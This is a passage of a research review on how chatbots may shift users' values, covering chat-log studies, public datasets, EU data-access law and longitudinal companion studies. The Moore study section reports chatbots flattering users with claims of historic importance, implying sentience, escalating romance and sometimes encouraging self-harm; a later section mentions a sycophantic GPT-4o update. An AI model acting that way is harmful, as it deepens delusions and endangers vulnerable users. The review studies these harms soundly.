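The second thing they measured was framing, or how people and the chatbot treat each other. GPT-4o classified ChatGPT's role as advisor in 47.6% of exchanges, assistant in 38.1% and companion in 14.2%. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. But companion exchanges rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's total. Role-play made up 43.3% of companion use, so some of these companions may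 have been characters in a story.

ChatGPT's behaviour seems to have changed more than its users' did. From mid-2024, the share of exchanges in which it presented itself as humanlike, for example by saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to 60%. The share in which users treated it as humanlike remained at 20% to 30%. The figure for users is hard to interpret because words like "you" and "please" counted as signs of treating it as humanlike.

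Karnam and colleagues define steering narrowly, counting an exchange as steered if ChatGPT ends a reply with a question or suggestion and the user goes along with it. Steering in this sense need not involve manipulation. If Ana asks for a recipe and accepts the offer of a shopping list, the exchange counts. Participants followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and didn't follow one in 24.6%, while ChatGPT made none in the remaining 57.1%. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50%.

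Longer conversations could explain some of that rise. If a user follows a suggestion in 10% of exchanges, the chance that they follow at least one is 27% (1 − 0.9³) in a conversation with three exchanges and 57% in one with eight, even though the user is no more compliant. Conversations that involved steering did get longer after GPT-4o came out.

Participants followed a suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, compared with 25.3% of those in which ChatGPT was an advisor. This fits the worry that people are easier to influence when they see a chatbot as a friend. But in role-play, following a suggestion may only mean continuing the story.

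These figures are approximate because GPT-4o's labels were right only 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure, in a check of 50 conversations. The trends are also averages across whoever was active each month, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers accounted for most of the trends in Copilot use. Karnam and colleagues could check whether the same is true here by repeating the analysis with only the people who had joined by 2023. The data should allow this, since participants had been active for almost two years on average.

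### Companionship by another name

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. 11.8% chose companionship as their main use of chatbots, but 51.0% used companionship terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words.

The two answers are compatible and don't show that people were hiding something. The question about main use allowed only one answer, so someone who chats with a character mostly for fun, and also thinks of it as a friend, would have had to leave one of these out.

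The questions' wording probably also widened the gap. The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, shows that the open question asked for a few keywords and gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of these suggest companionship, so more people may have written "friend" than would have done so unprompted. The companionship option in the other question referred to a "human-like means of interaction with social value", which is not how most people would describe a friendship.

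Even so, the gap shows how much researchers can miss with a single survey question. When people name their main use, they may give their reason for opening the app and leave out what the chatbot has come to mean to them. Among those who said they mainly used chatbots for entertainment, 52.7% still described the relationship in terms like "friend" or "emotional support". Researchers could miss just as much with a question such as "Has the chatbot changed what matters to you?" Ana might say no because she thinks of her chatbot as a recipe helper.

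In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 237 participants donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. Emotional support came up in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%. They also report that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but that the share was only 47.8% among donors who named something other than companionship as their main use. These two figures can't both be right if nearly nine in ten donors named another main use, as participants did in the full survey.

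Participants also chose which chats to share. People who had used the platform longer, confided more in chatbots or had lower wellbeing were more likely to donate. The donated chats may therefore be more emotional than a typical user's.

The study measured companionship use in three ways, from the main-use question, the descriptions and the chats, and all three measures were associated with lower wellbeing. But people who already feel worse may be more likely to look for a companion, and a one-off survey can't show which came first. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests more about cause than the data can support.

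Some participants worried that chatbots had changed what they expected from real relationships. That could be a change in values, and a full chat history would be a good place to look for it. But the researchers' software analysed each session separately, so it could not follow a relationship from one conversation to the next.

### Logs of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied much more severe cases. They collected chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom had died by suicide. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

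The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. Some cover sycophancy, such as a chatbot telling users that their ideas have historic importance. Others cover romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and violence or self-harm. A Gemini model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, using the three messages before it as context.

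It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or users may have been more likely to send them when they were already absorbed.

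Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

Some codes are much more reliable than others. In a hand-checked sample, people agreed with the model's label for 13 of the 14 messages it had marked as claims of sentience, but for only 4 of the 13 it had marked as giving the user or their ideas grand significance. The reported share of chatbot messages with that second label, 37.5%, is therefore probably too high. Two participants wrote or received nearly half of all the messages, so percentages based on the whole collection largely reflect their chats. For some results, the researchers gave each participant equal weight.

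The study can't show how common such spirals are, or what sets these users apart from other heavy users, because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. A comparison with people who talked to GPT-4o just as much without being harmed would be very useful.

A delusion can change how someone acts without changing their values. One participant told a chatbot they would no longer pay "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here." This person had presumably always opposed slavery, but seems to have come to believe that a chatbot could be a slave. If they stopped believing that, they would probably drop their moral objection to the company too.

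Full logs also preserve the order of events. Another participant first asked for career advice, later talked mostly about spirituality and romance, and then started planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. The career advice might never have come up in an interview afterwards.

### Public collections and early habits

WildChat's creators collected chats from people who used their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots on the website Hugging Face and agreed to have the conversations published. Anyone can check a finding based on these chats, which is rarely possible with company logs. But most of the records are far too short to show a change in values, as Karnam and colleagues found when they compared a large version of WildChat with their own data:

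| | WildChat | Donated ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,641,054 | 300 |
| Average conversations per user | 1.8 | 461 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Average period of activity | 2.2 days | 714 days |

Only 837 WildChat users had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, the minimum for inclusion in Karnam and colleagues' study. Reactivity may also be a problem, because users knew in advance that strangers could read what they wrote. Someone in Ana's position might ask for a recipe there but discuss her family troubles elsewhere.

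Researchers also can't be sure which chats come from the same person. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their internet address, so two people in one household may look like one user, and one person who chats at home and at work may look like two. If Ana and her brother shared a connection, an analyst might mistake their different views on family for one user's change of mind.

Other public collections have similar limits. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models but little information about the users, and ShareGPT consists of individual ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share.

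WildChat is more useful for studying habits that form quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users. They separated what the user asked for in the first message of each session from how the user phrased it. People kept bringing new kinds of requests but soon settled on a few ways of phrasing them. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that, after 20 sessions, the average regular user had made about 14 kinds of requests using only three or four kinds of phrasing.

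Users also tended to keep their early wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This could mean that early choices become habits, or just that polite people are polite from the start. Zhu and colleagues allowed for differences between users in their statistical model, but they compared people who used a word early with people who didn't, so they couldn't fully separate these explanations. They acknowledge that the data can't establish causes.

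These habits of phrasing matter to anyone trying to detect value change in text. If Ana's wording changes in her first week, she may only be learning how to talk to a chatbot, so her baseline should include some chats from after that week. A new model can also affect wording. When 246 WildChat users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that users' habits also persist in WildChat. But they warn that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user, because its users differed from Copilot's.

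### Coding a change in Ana's values

Suppose Ana donates her history, and an analyst wants to know whether she has come to rank independence above family. Here are five of her messages, with the codes a model might assign if it read each one on its own:

| Date | Ana's message | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | "Lunch at Mum's on Sunday. I'm shattered, but you turn up for family." | Family first |
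| 2 March | "You said I'm allowed to keep a weekend for myself. Maybe I am." | Own wishes first (tentative) |
| 20 April | "I owe nothing to the house that raised me. I ride at dawn." | Own wishes first |
| 9 June | "I'm done with Sundays. From now on I come first." | Own wishes first |
| 7 July | "My brother asked me to help him move and I said no. It's my weekend." | Own wishes first |

Judging by these codes, Ana's values changed within six months, starting with a suggestion from the chatbot. But the analyst should look more closely at every message after January.

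In March, Ana credits the chatbot with the idea. The analyst can check in the chat history whether the chatbot said this, and whether she had already asked for permission to stay at home. If she had, the chatbot may have been repeating her own view.

The April message is a line from a fantasy story that Ana and the chatbot were writing together. Moore and colleagues told their model to exclude fiction from several codes, but three earlier messages would not reveal a story that began forty messages before. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* appears to contain a real example. Under emotional support, it lists a user who wants the strength "to carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a fantasy character than a person describing their own life.

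Deleting all role-play would also be a mistake, because one of Moore and colleagues' participants started by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. It seems better to label the fiction and analyse it separately.

Ana may never have acted on what she wrote in June. She could have written it after an argument and gone to lunch as usual the following Sunday. If she stopped mentioning the lunches, that wouldn't show she had stopped going, because people rarely tell a chatbot about an uneventful meal. The analyst should record whether each message expresses a feeling, a plan or something Ana says she did.

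The July message is the best evidence of a value change, because Ana reports an action that has nothing to do with lunch. But the chat may leave out that she had hurt her back or had already helped her brother move twice that year. Her history also wouldn't include a conversation with a friend who had been telling her to put herself first. The analyst would have to ask Ana or her brother about these other explanations.

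With the full history, the analyst could compare how often Ana favours her own wishes in family conflicts early on and later. Coding errors would affect the result. If the true share is *p* and the model labels 75% of messages correctly, whichever side Ana takes, the measured share will be about:

0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)

A real rise from 20% to 80% would then look like a rise from 35% to 65%, so random errors make a change look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on vocabulary can make a change appear where there was none. If the model treats "boundaries" as a sign of independence, Ana's score will rise as soon as she starts using the word.

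Human coders can also misread messages if they know what the user later did. An analyst who has heard that Ana stopped going to the lunches may see signs of it in every message from February on. To avoid this, someone else could shuffle the excerpts and remove the dates, leaving enough of each conversation for the analyst to recognise a story or a joke. Ana could help settle the doubtful cases after she has described in her own words what has changed.

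## How outside researchers obtain platform data

Ana can donate only what her chatbot's maker lets her download. Her file might show that the chatbot started criticising her mother in March, but not that the company had rewritten its instructions the week before. Researchers have four main ways to get platform data, and some of them reach further than her download does:

| Route | What it can yield | Who decides |
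|---|---|---|
| A user's legal right to their own data | One person's chats and other data about them | The user |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Internal data about many users, including results of experiments | A regulator |
| A partnership with the company | Potentially anything the company holds | The company |
| Statistics that the company publishes | Totals and averages | The company |

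### A user's right to their own data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users two rights to their data. Under Article 15, they can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and details such as why it uses the data and who receives it. Under Article 20, they can get the data they provided in a machine-readable format and pass it on, for example to a research team. The company normally has a month to respond and usually can't charge a fee.

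Article 15 also covers the conclusions a company has drawn about a person. European regulators interpret the data a person "provided" to include activity that a service observed, such as when Ana logged in, but not these conclusions. If the company has labelled her as lonely, she would need Article 15 to find out. Researchers should therefore consider giving participants an access request letter to send to the company and instructions for the export button. Uber drivers have already used access requests to defend their rights at work, as Turki notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

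Neither right helps much with a company's general design decisions. Instructions that are the same for every user are not data about Ana, and companies can withhold some information to protect trade secrets or other people's rights.

Access requests may also become easier to refuse. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies reject a request as abusive if someone makes it for purposes other than protecting their data. Donating chats to a study might count as such a purpose. The member states agreed their own negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law has not changed yet because they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

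### AI-Wrapped

Many people don't want to download their chats and give them to researchers. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) offered people a report on their own habits in return for their chats, modelled on Spotify's yearly listening summary. Participants uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories and could delete anything they didn't want to share. Software removed personal details, and an OpenAI model analysed the rest under an agreement that OpenAI would not keep the data. The researchers kept only the analysis.

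Between late December 2025 and the start of February 2026, 82 American adults took part, contributing 48,495 conversations from 2025. The tool flagged 73.2% of participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotions or working lives. Because it gave every participant three "red flags" and three "green flags", even someone with healthy habits would have received three warnings, so the 73.2% figure is weak evidence of how common over-reliance is.

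The tool would also be of limited use for studying value change. It analysed only what users wrote and summarised the whole year at once. It could not show whether Ana or her chatbot first brought up independence, or whether she cared more about it in July than in January.

Fang and colleagues give two reasons why such data are hard to collect. Exporting chats ranges "from cumbersome to impossible", depending on the company, and participants worried about being judged, despite the safeguards. Fang and colleagues expect studies that need the raw conversations to have even more trouble recruiting. This seems right, because removing a participant's name does little to help if she is afraid of what a researcher will think of her.

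The report itself could cause reactivity. Participants wanted tools to help them change their behaviour, and some were surprised by how much they had told the chatbot. A team that plans to collect chats twice should probably withhold the report until after the second collection.

### Who can use Article 40

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40 requires the largest of these services to give researchers data. It applies to services that have over 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Paragraph 12 covers publicly visible data, which is of little use for studying private chats. Paragraph 4 covers internal data, but only for "vetted" researchers.

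The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions for vetted status and the permitted research purposes. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They may ask only for data they need, and must publish their results free of charge. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what companies do about them. The listed risks include harm to minors, mental well-being, private and family life, and consumer protection.

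A change in values is not on that list. To get chats like Ana's, researchers would have to argue that chatbots may be damaging family life or mental health. Their case might be good if chatbots were isolating users from their relatives, but weaker if users had calmly come to prefer more independence. If most approved studies look for harm, they will probably find more of it than neutral studies would.

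Researchers apply through a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, either in their own country or in the country where the service has its EU base. The coordinator in the service's country makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The coordinator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request for the data or tell the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
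2. Under Article 40, the company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
3. If the company still objects, it can ask for mediation, which can take up to 65 working days in all.

If every stage takes the full time allowed, researchers will wait nearly eight months, a long time when the product they want to study may change several times a year.

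### Whether ChatGPT's conversations are covered

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT must meet the Act's additional obligations by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is the only stand-alone chatbot on the list of designated services. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary of the law updated on 18 October, records no later additions. The designations do not cover companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI.

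It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT is covered. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. An OpenAI spokesperson referred more narrowly to "ChatGPT search" in a statement to PYMNTS, quoted in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. If only ChatGPT search is covered, researchers might not be able to obtain a conversation about Ana's mother that involved no web search.

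Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT search are only some of ChatGPT's users there. They suggest that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does, researchers can request data to study those risks. The first request for ordinary conversations will probably test this argument.

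Reddit's designation on the same day could be useful sooner. Researchers who study r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have had to rely on posts, which don't show what members read before writing them. Under the Commission's regulation, researchers can request data on individual users' exposure to content, which they could use to check whether a newcomer adopted a principle only after reading other members' posts about it.

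### The first applications

Few researchers seem to have obtained any data this way. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of the applications were about social media.

Accounts from September conflict on whether anyone had vetted access yet. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using it to investigate Google's AI summaries. But regulators had not approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes on a talk the social scientist Katrin Weller gave later that month (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Perhaps AlgorithmWatch had applied but not yet been given access.

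In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a rejected application they made with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The application failed on five of seven counts, although two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot for Article 40. They had full-time jobs at Dutch universities but failed to prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They also had not explained well enough why they needed the data or what they would publish.

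The same regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will handle ChatGPT. According to its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it assesses documents only in English or Irish and recommends talking to a data protection officer before applying. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest treating an application as a legal procedure led by the university, with lawyers and security staff involved from the start. This approach favours large universities over the small teams that do much of the interviewing and fieldwork.

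### Partnerships and published statistics

A company can give a research partner far more data than the law requires, and much faster. It can also choose the partner and the research question. Anthropic's decision to open Clio to three outside institutions is an example.

The best-known example from social media is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The outside academics had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the research trustworthy in his *Science* article "Independence by permission" (2023) but did not recommend the project as a model.

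Researchers can use published statistics without permission, but these are hard to check and often too coarse. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Almost everyone could be devoting about one message in 50 to these subjects, or 2% of users could be talking about little else. The second possibility would be far more worrying, but the overall percentage would be the same in both cases.

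Company figures can also be wrong. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had supplied to academics left out about half of its American users. A researcher had noticed a discrepancy, but only because Facebook had published other figures that he could compare with the data.

Recent laws on companion chatbots will add little to the data available to outside researchers. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from these reports, but the reports won't include conversations. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting it. New York's companion law requires safety procedures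 and reminders that the user is talking to an AI, but it doesn't require such reports.

### What the chats leave out

Even a complete chat history contains only what Ana and the chatbot wrote. It omits much of what the company did to produce the conversation:

| Missing information | What it could explain about Ana's chats |
|---|---|
| System prompt (hidden instructions that the chatbot receives before the conversation) | The chatbot may have asked about her family every night because the company told it to ask personal questions |
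| Exact model version | It may have become more flattering in April because of an update, rather than because of anything Ana wrote |
| Memory contents (notes the system stores about a user) | It may have brought up her mother during a chat about recipes because it had saved "finds family draining" in February |
| Experiments on users | Ana may have been in a group that received a more talkative version |
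| Engagement data, such as notifications and time spent | She may have opened the app on Sunday mornings because it had just sent her a message |

Without this information, researchers could easily mistake a product decision for Ana's own choice, or the reverse. Suppose she chatted for an hour every Sunday. If the app sent her a notification each time, the company contributed to the habit. If she had turned notifications off and opened the app herself, the habit looks more like her own choice, though the conversations may still have given her a reason to return.

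The same model name can refer to different versions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. A chat history could show "GPT-4o" before, during and after the update. If Ana's chatbot agreed with all her complaints that week, a researcher would need a dated record of changes to the model to know why.

Memory can also let one argument affect a chatbot's responses for months. If the chatbot saved a note after Ana argued with her mother in February, it might treat Ana as someone who dislikes her family long after the two had made up. A researcher who saw only the chats might conclude that Ana kept returning to the subject.

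Experiments are probably the most valuable of these data, because companies often assign users to versions at random. Suppose half of new users got a chatbot that ended every reply with a personal question. Researchers could then compare how often users put their own wishes first when they described family conflicts:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| With questions | 40% | 46% |
| Without questions | 40% | 41% |

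The estimated effect of the questions is the difference between the two changes:

(46 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 5 percentage points

People got one version or the other at random, so things like age and the time of year should affect both groups about equally. The comparison would therefore be much better evidence of a cause than Ana's history alone, but it would not show whether the questions changed Ana in particular, or whether they changed people's values or only how they talked about their families.

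Researchers can request at least some of this under Article 40. Examples in the Commission's regulation include experiment results, engagement histories and data used for personalised recommendations. Companies should also supply documentation, such as records of changes. The regulation does not mention system prompts or chatbot memories, but its list of examples is open-ended.

Researchers may find it hard to know what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but according to Bruns's notes, Weller finds these superficial so far. Researchers can also request data that the catalogues don't list. A company could easily answer a request for "data about personalisation" with something useless. It would be better to ask for every system prompt and stored memory that applied to the sampled users between January and July, with dates.

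Companies may also dispute what counts as data. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms limit the term to anonymous, aggregated figures in predefined sets, and that they can do this because the law never defines it. Average session lengths, for example, would be of little use to a researcher studying how a chatbot persuaded a user to skip lunch.

### Other people in the chats

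Ana's mother and brother haven't consented to her donating her chats, and hiding Ana's identity doesn't protect them. Anu Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, made a similar point in a letter about Google's search data. She wrote that even when the person who typed a query is made anonymous, the GDPR still fully applies to anyone else whose personal data the query contains.

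Researchers don't always need consent, though. Under the Commission's regulation, vetted researchers who want personal data can rely on the public interest or their own legitimate interests, with further conditions for sensitive subjects such as health. A team could therefore, in principle, study Ana's chats without asking her or her mother. This would remove much of the selection bias in donated data, but it would also be a serious intrusion, since people who confide in a chatbot probably don't expect a university to read the conversation.

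The regulator can reduce the risk by requiring researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment that doesn't let them take the data away. This seems like the minimum it should require for intimate chats.

Removing names is rarely enough, because a few ordinary details can identify someone. Suppose Ana lives in a town of 100,000 people, and her chats reveal three unrelated facts. She works late on Saturdays (true of one resident in 20), her brother moved house that summer (one in 50), and a colleague left to look after a parent (one in 200). The number of residents one would expect to match all three by chance is:

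100,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 0.5

Anyone who knows the town and finds a match has therefore probably found Ana. Removing these details would protect her better, but the brother's move is some of the best evidence about whether her values changed. A study of value change needs events from several parts of someone's life, and those events make the person recognisable.

EU law may soon be clearer about data in which codes replace names. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names this way.

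### Why companies restrict access, and who controls the results

Companies have some good reasons to be careful about sharing data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Chatbot conversations are often more revealing than that data. Companies also worry that releasing documents such as system prompts would help competitors, or help users get round safety rules.

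But privacy is a convenient argument for a company that also wants to avoid scrutiny. Barry Schwartz reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026) that Google is appealing an EU order to share search data with competitors, which it says would expose "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The worry about anonymity is reasonable, and so is the suspicion that Google doesn't want to help its rivals. According to Bruns's notes, some of the platforms that called their data too sensitive for researchers also sell it.

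Under the Commission's regulation, commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure environment or a confidentiality agreement. Companies also can't restrict which analytical tools researchers use.

Those conditions make the results harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that vetted researchers won't be able to share the data outside their team, so reviewers can't rerun the analysis. They think some of the most sensitive findings may not suit an ordinary academic paper. A regulator could let a second team repeat the work in the same secure environment.

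When researchers partner with a company, the contract should let them publish without the company's approval and limit its review to checking for private information within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Researchers should register their analysis plan before they see the data, and publish a list of anything they asked for and didn't get. Then, if OpenAI or Anthropic declined to share its experiments on users, readers would at least know that the experiments existed.

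## Studies that follow users for weeks and combine several kinds of data

Suppose a company gave researchers all the data they asked for, and the records showed Ana's priorities shifting steadily from family towards independence between January and July. The researchers still couldn't say that the chatbot caused the shift. People's priorities also change when they switch jobs, leave home or lose someone, and a person who is already pulling away from her family may start talking to a chatbot for that reason.

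To separate these possibilities, researchers follow people for weeks or months and carefully choose whom to compare them with. Several teams have also combined questionnaires with chats, platform records or interviews.

### What a baseline, a comparison group and random assignment rule out

A baseline is a measurement taken before someone starts using the chatbot. Without one, researchers who find that companion users care little about tradition can't tell whether those users ever cared about it. Even with a baseline, researchers can't be sure what caused a change. If 200 companion users score 0.4 points higher on independence in July than in January, the cause could be the season, the economy or practice at filling in the questionnaire rather than the chatbot.

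A comparison group helps researchers account for causes that affect everyone. If 200 similar people without a companion rise by 0.3 points over the same months, only the remaining 0.1 points of the first group's rise could be due to the companion. Even that 0.1 could come from whatever led the first group to download a companion, such as a break-up. If researchers assign the companion at random, break-ups should be about equally common in both groups.

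Random assignment also controls for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average. People may download a companion app in an unusually lonely month, and the next month would probably be less lonely anyway.

A long follow-up does not replace these safeguards. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. But all the participants had used Character.AI for over a month before the first survey, and 63% did not complete the second. Users whose friendships were already fading might also have kept using a companion and felt worse, even if the companion caused neither the fading friendships nor the lower well-being.

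### Two years of Reddit posts and 18 interviews

When researchers can't assign people at random, they can compare people who were similar beforehand. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit from phrases such as "my Replika". They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They did the same for users of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT and about voice assistants, and collected two years of posts from people who had not posted about AI assistants.

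The researchers then estimated how likely each person was to be in the Replika group, based on how often they had posted, which words they had used and how much distress they had expressed. They compared only people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 of the Replika users. Language expressing loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more among these users than in any of the three comparison groups.

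Matching accounts only for differences that show up in earlier posts. A bereavement the week before someone downloaded Replika could lead them both to download it and to write about loneliness. One of the 18 companion users the team interviewed had lost his partner, and gave his chatbot the persona of a celebrity who reminded him of her. Users may also first post in a forum months after they start using the chatbot. The researchers analysed everything a user posted on Reddit, including posts in Replika forums, where people often explain that they are lonely.

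The interviewees described comfort and growing social confidence, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. Their accounts make it easier to see how a companion could both help and harm the same person. But the researchers recruited the interviewees separately from the Reddit sample, so the interviews can't show whether a particular Reddit user's posts expressing loneliness came before or after they started using a companion.

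Several teams have run trials that assign people AI companions at random. Yuan and colleagues argue that such trials would be neither practical nor ethical, because people adopt companions for personal reasons. They are right that an assigned companion differs from one a person has chosen.

### ChatGPT in ordinary use and in a trial

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (2025) used software to label over 3 million real conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". They also compared very heavy users of the advanced voice mode with randomly chosen voice users, received 4,076 survey responses from the two groups, and followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months.

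Even among the heavy users, most had few emotional conversations. A small group had them constantly, and a small group had more of them over time. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something in these users' lives caused this.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

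On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT. Random assignment does let them compare voice with text.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, and those with less active social lives at the start tended to use it more. The least sociable participants also tended to become more sociable despite their heavier use, while the most sociable tended to become less so, which looks like regression to the mean.

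The two studies produced different results on voice. In ordinary use, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, the researchers found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional, and ChatGPT's own messages contained emotional cues more often in the text version than in either voice version. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. A researcher with only the company's logs could easily have concluded that voice leads people to have such conversations.

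The trial may also have understated the effects of voice. Participants averaged little more than the required five minutes a day, and many had to discuss topics they hadn't chosen. Phang and colleagues think this probably reduced emotional use.

In the trial, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent, but this result is hard to interpret. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so the voice probably lengthened their use. Adjusting for time then removes part of the voice's effect, and random assignment no longer ensures that the groups being compared are alike.

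### What people bring to a new chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 Replika and Character.AI users about their companions. They then had 110 of these users talk once a week to Study Bot, a chatbot with no designed personality. By the fourth week, 84 participants remained.

Participants rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures as their own companion, including how attached they felt and how capable of thinking and planning it seemed. In the first week, the two sets of ratings were already fairly close. The gap widened in the second week, perhaps as the novelty wore off, and began to shrink in the third.

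Hwang and colleagues describe this as convergence, which accurately describes the direction, but nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly in the fourth week, including the intensity of the bond. People who disliked Study Bot may have been more likely to drop out, which would have raised the later averages. Because no group used a different chatbot, it is hard to say how much of the pattern came from Study Bot.

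The more useful result for studying values is that people's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot. Someone who has spent a year with a Replika brings that experience to a new chatbot, and the Replika may already have changed what they want from one. Researchers who want to find out how companions affect people should therefore start with people who have never had one.

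In the five-week Microsoft study *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT or Pi for at least ten minutes a day. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet and AI as they normally did. The researchers balanced the groups on characteristics such as gender, AI use and mental health.

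Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points among the 89 participants, and the empathy they perceived in it rose by 26 points. They also became more comfortable seeking personal help from AI, which is a preference shift. But balancing accounts only for the characteristics that researchers measure. The suggested activities also included building an emotional connection with the AI, so when the questionnaire asked participants whether they felt attached to it, some may have given the answer that the instructions seemed to call for.

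### Liking a companion and doing well

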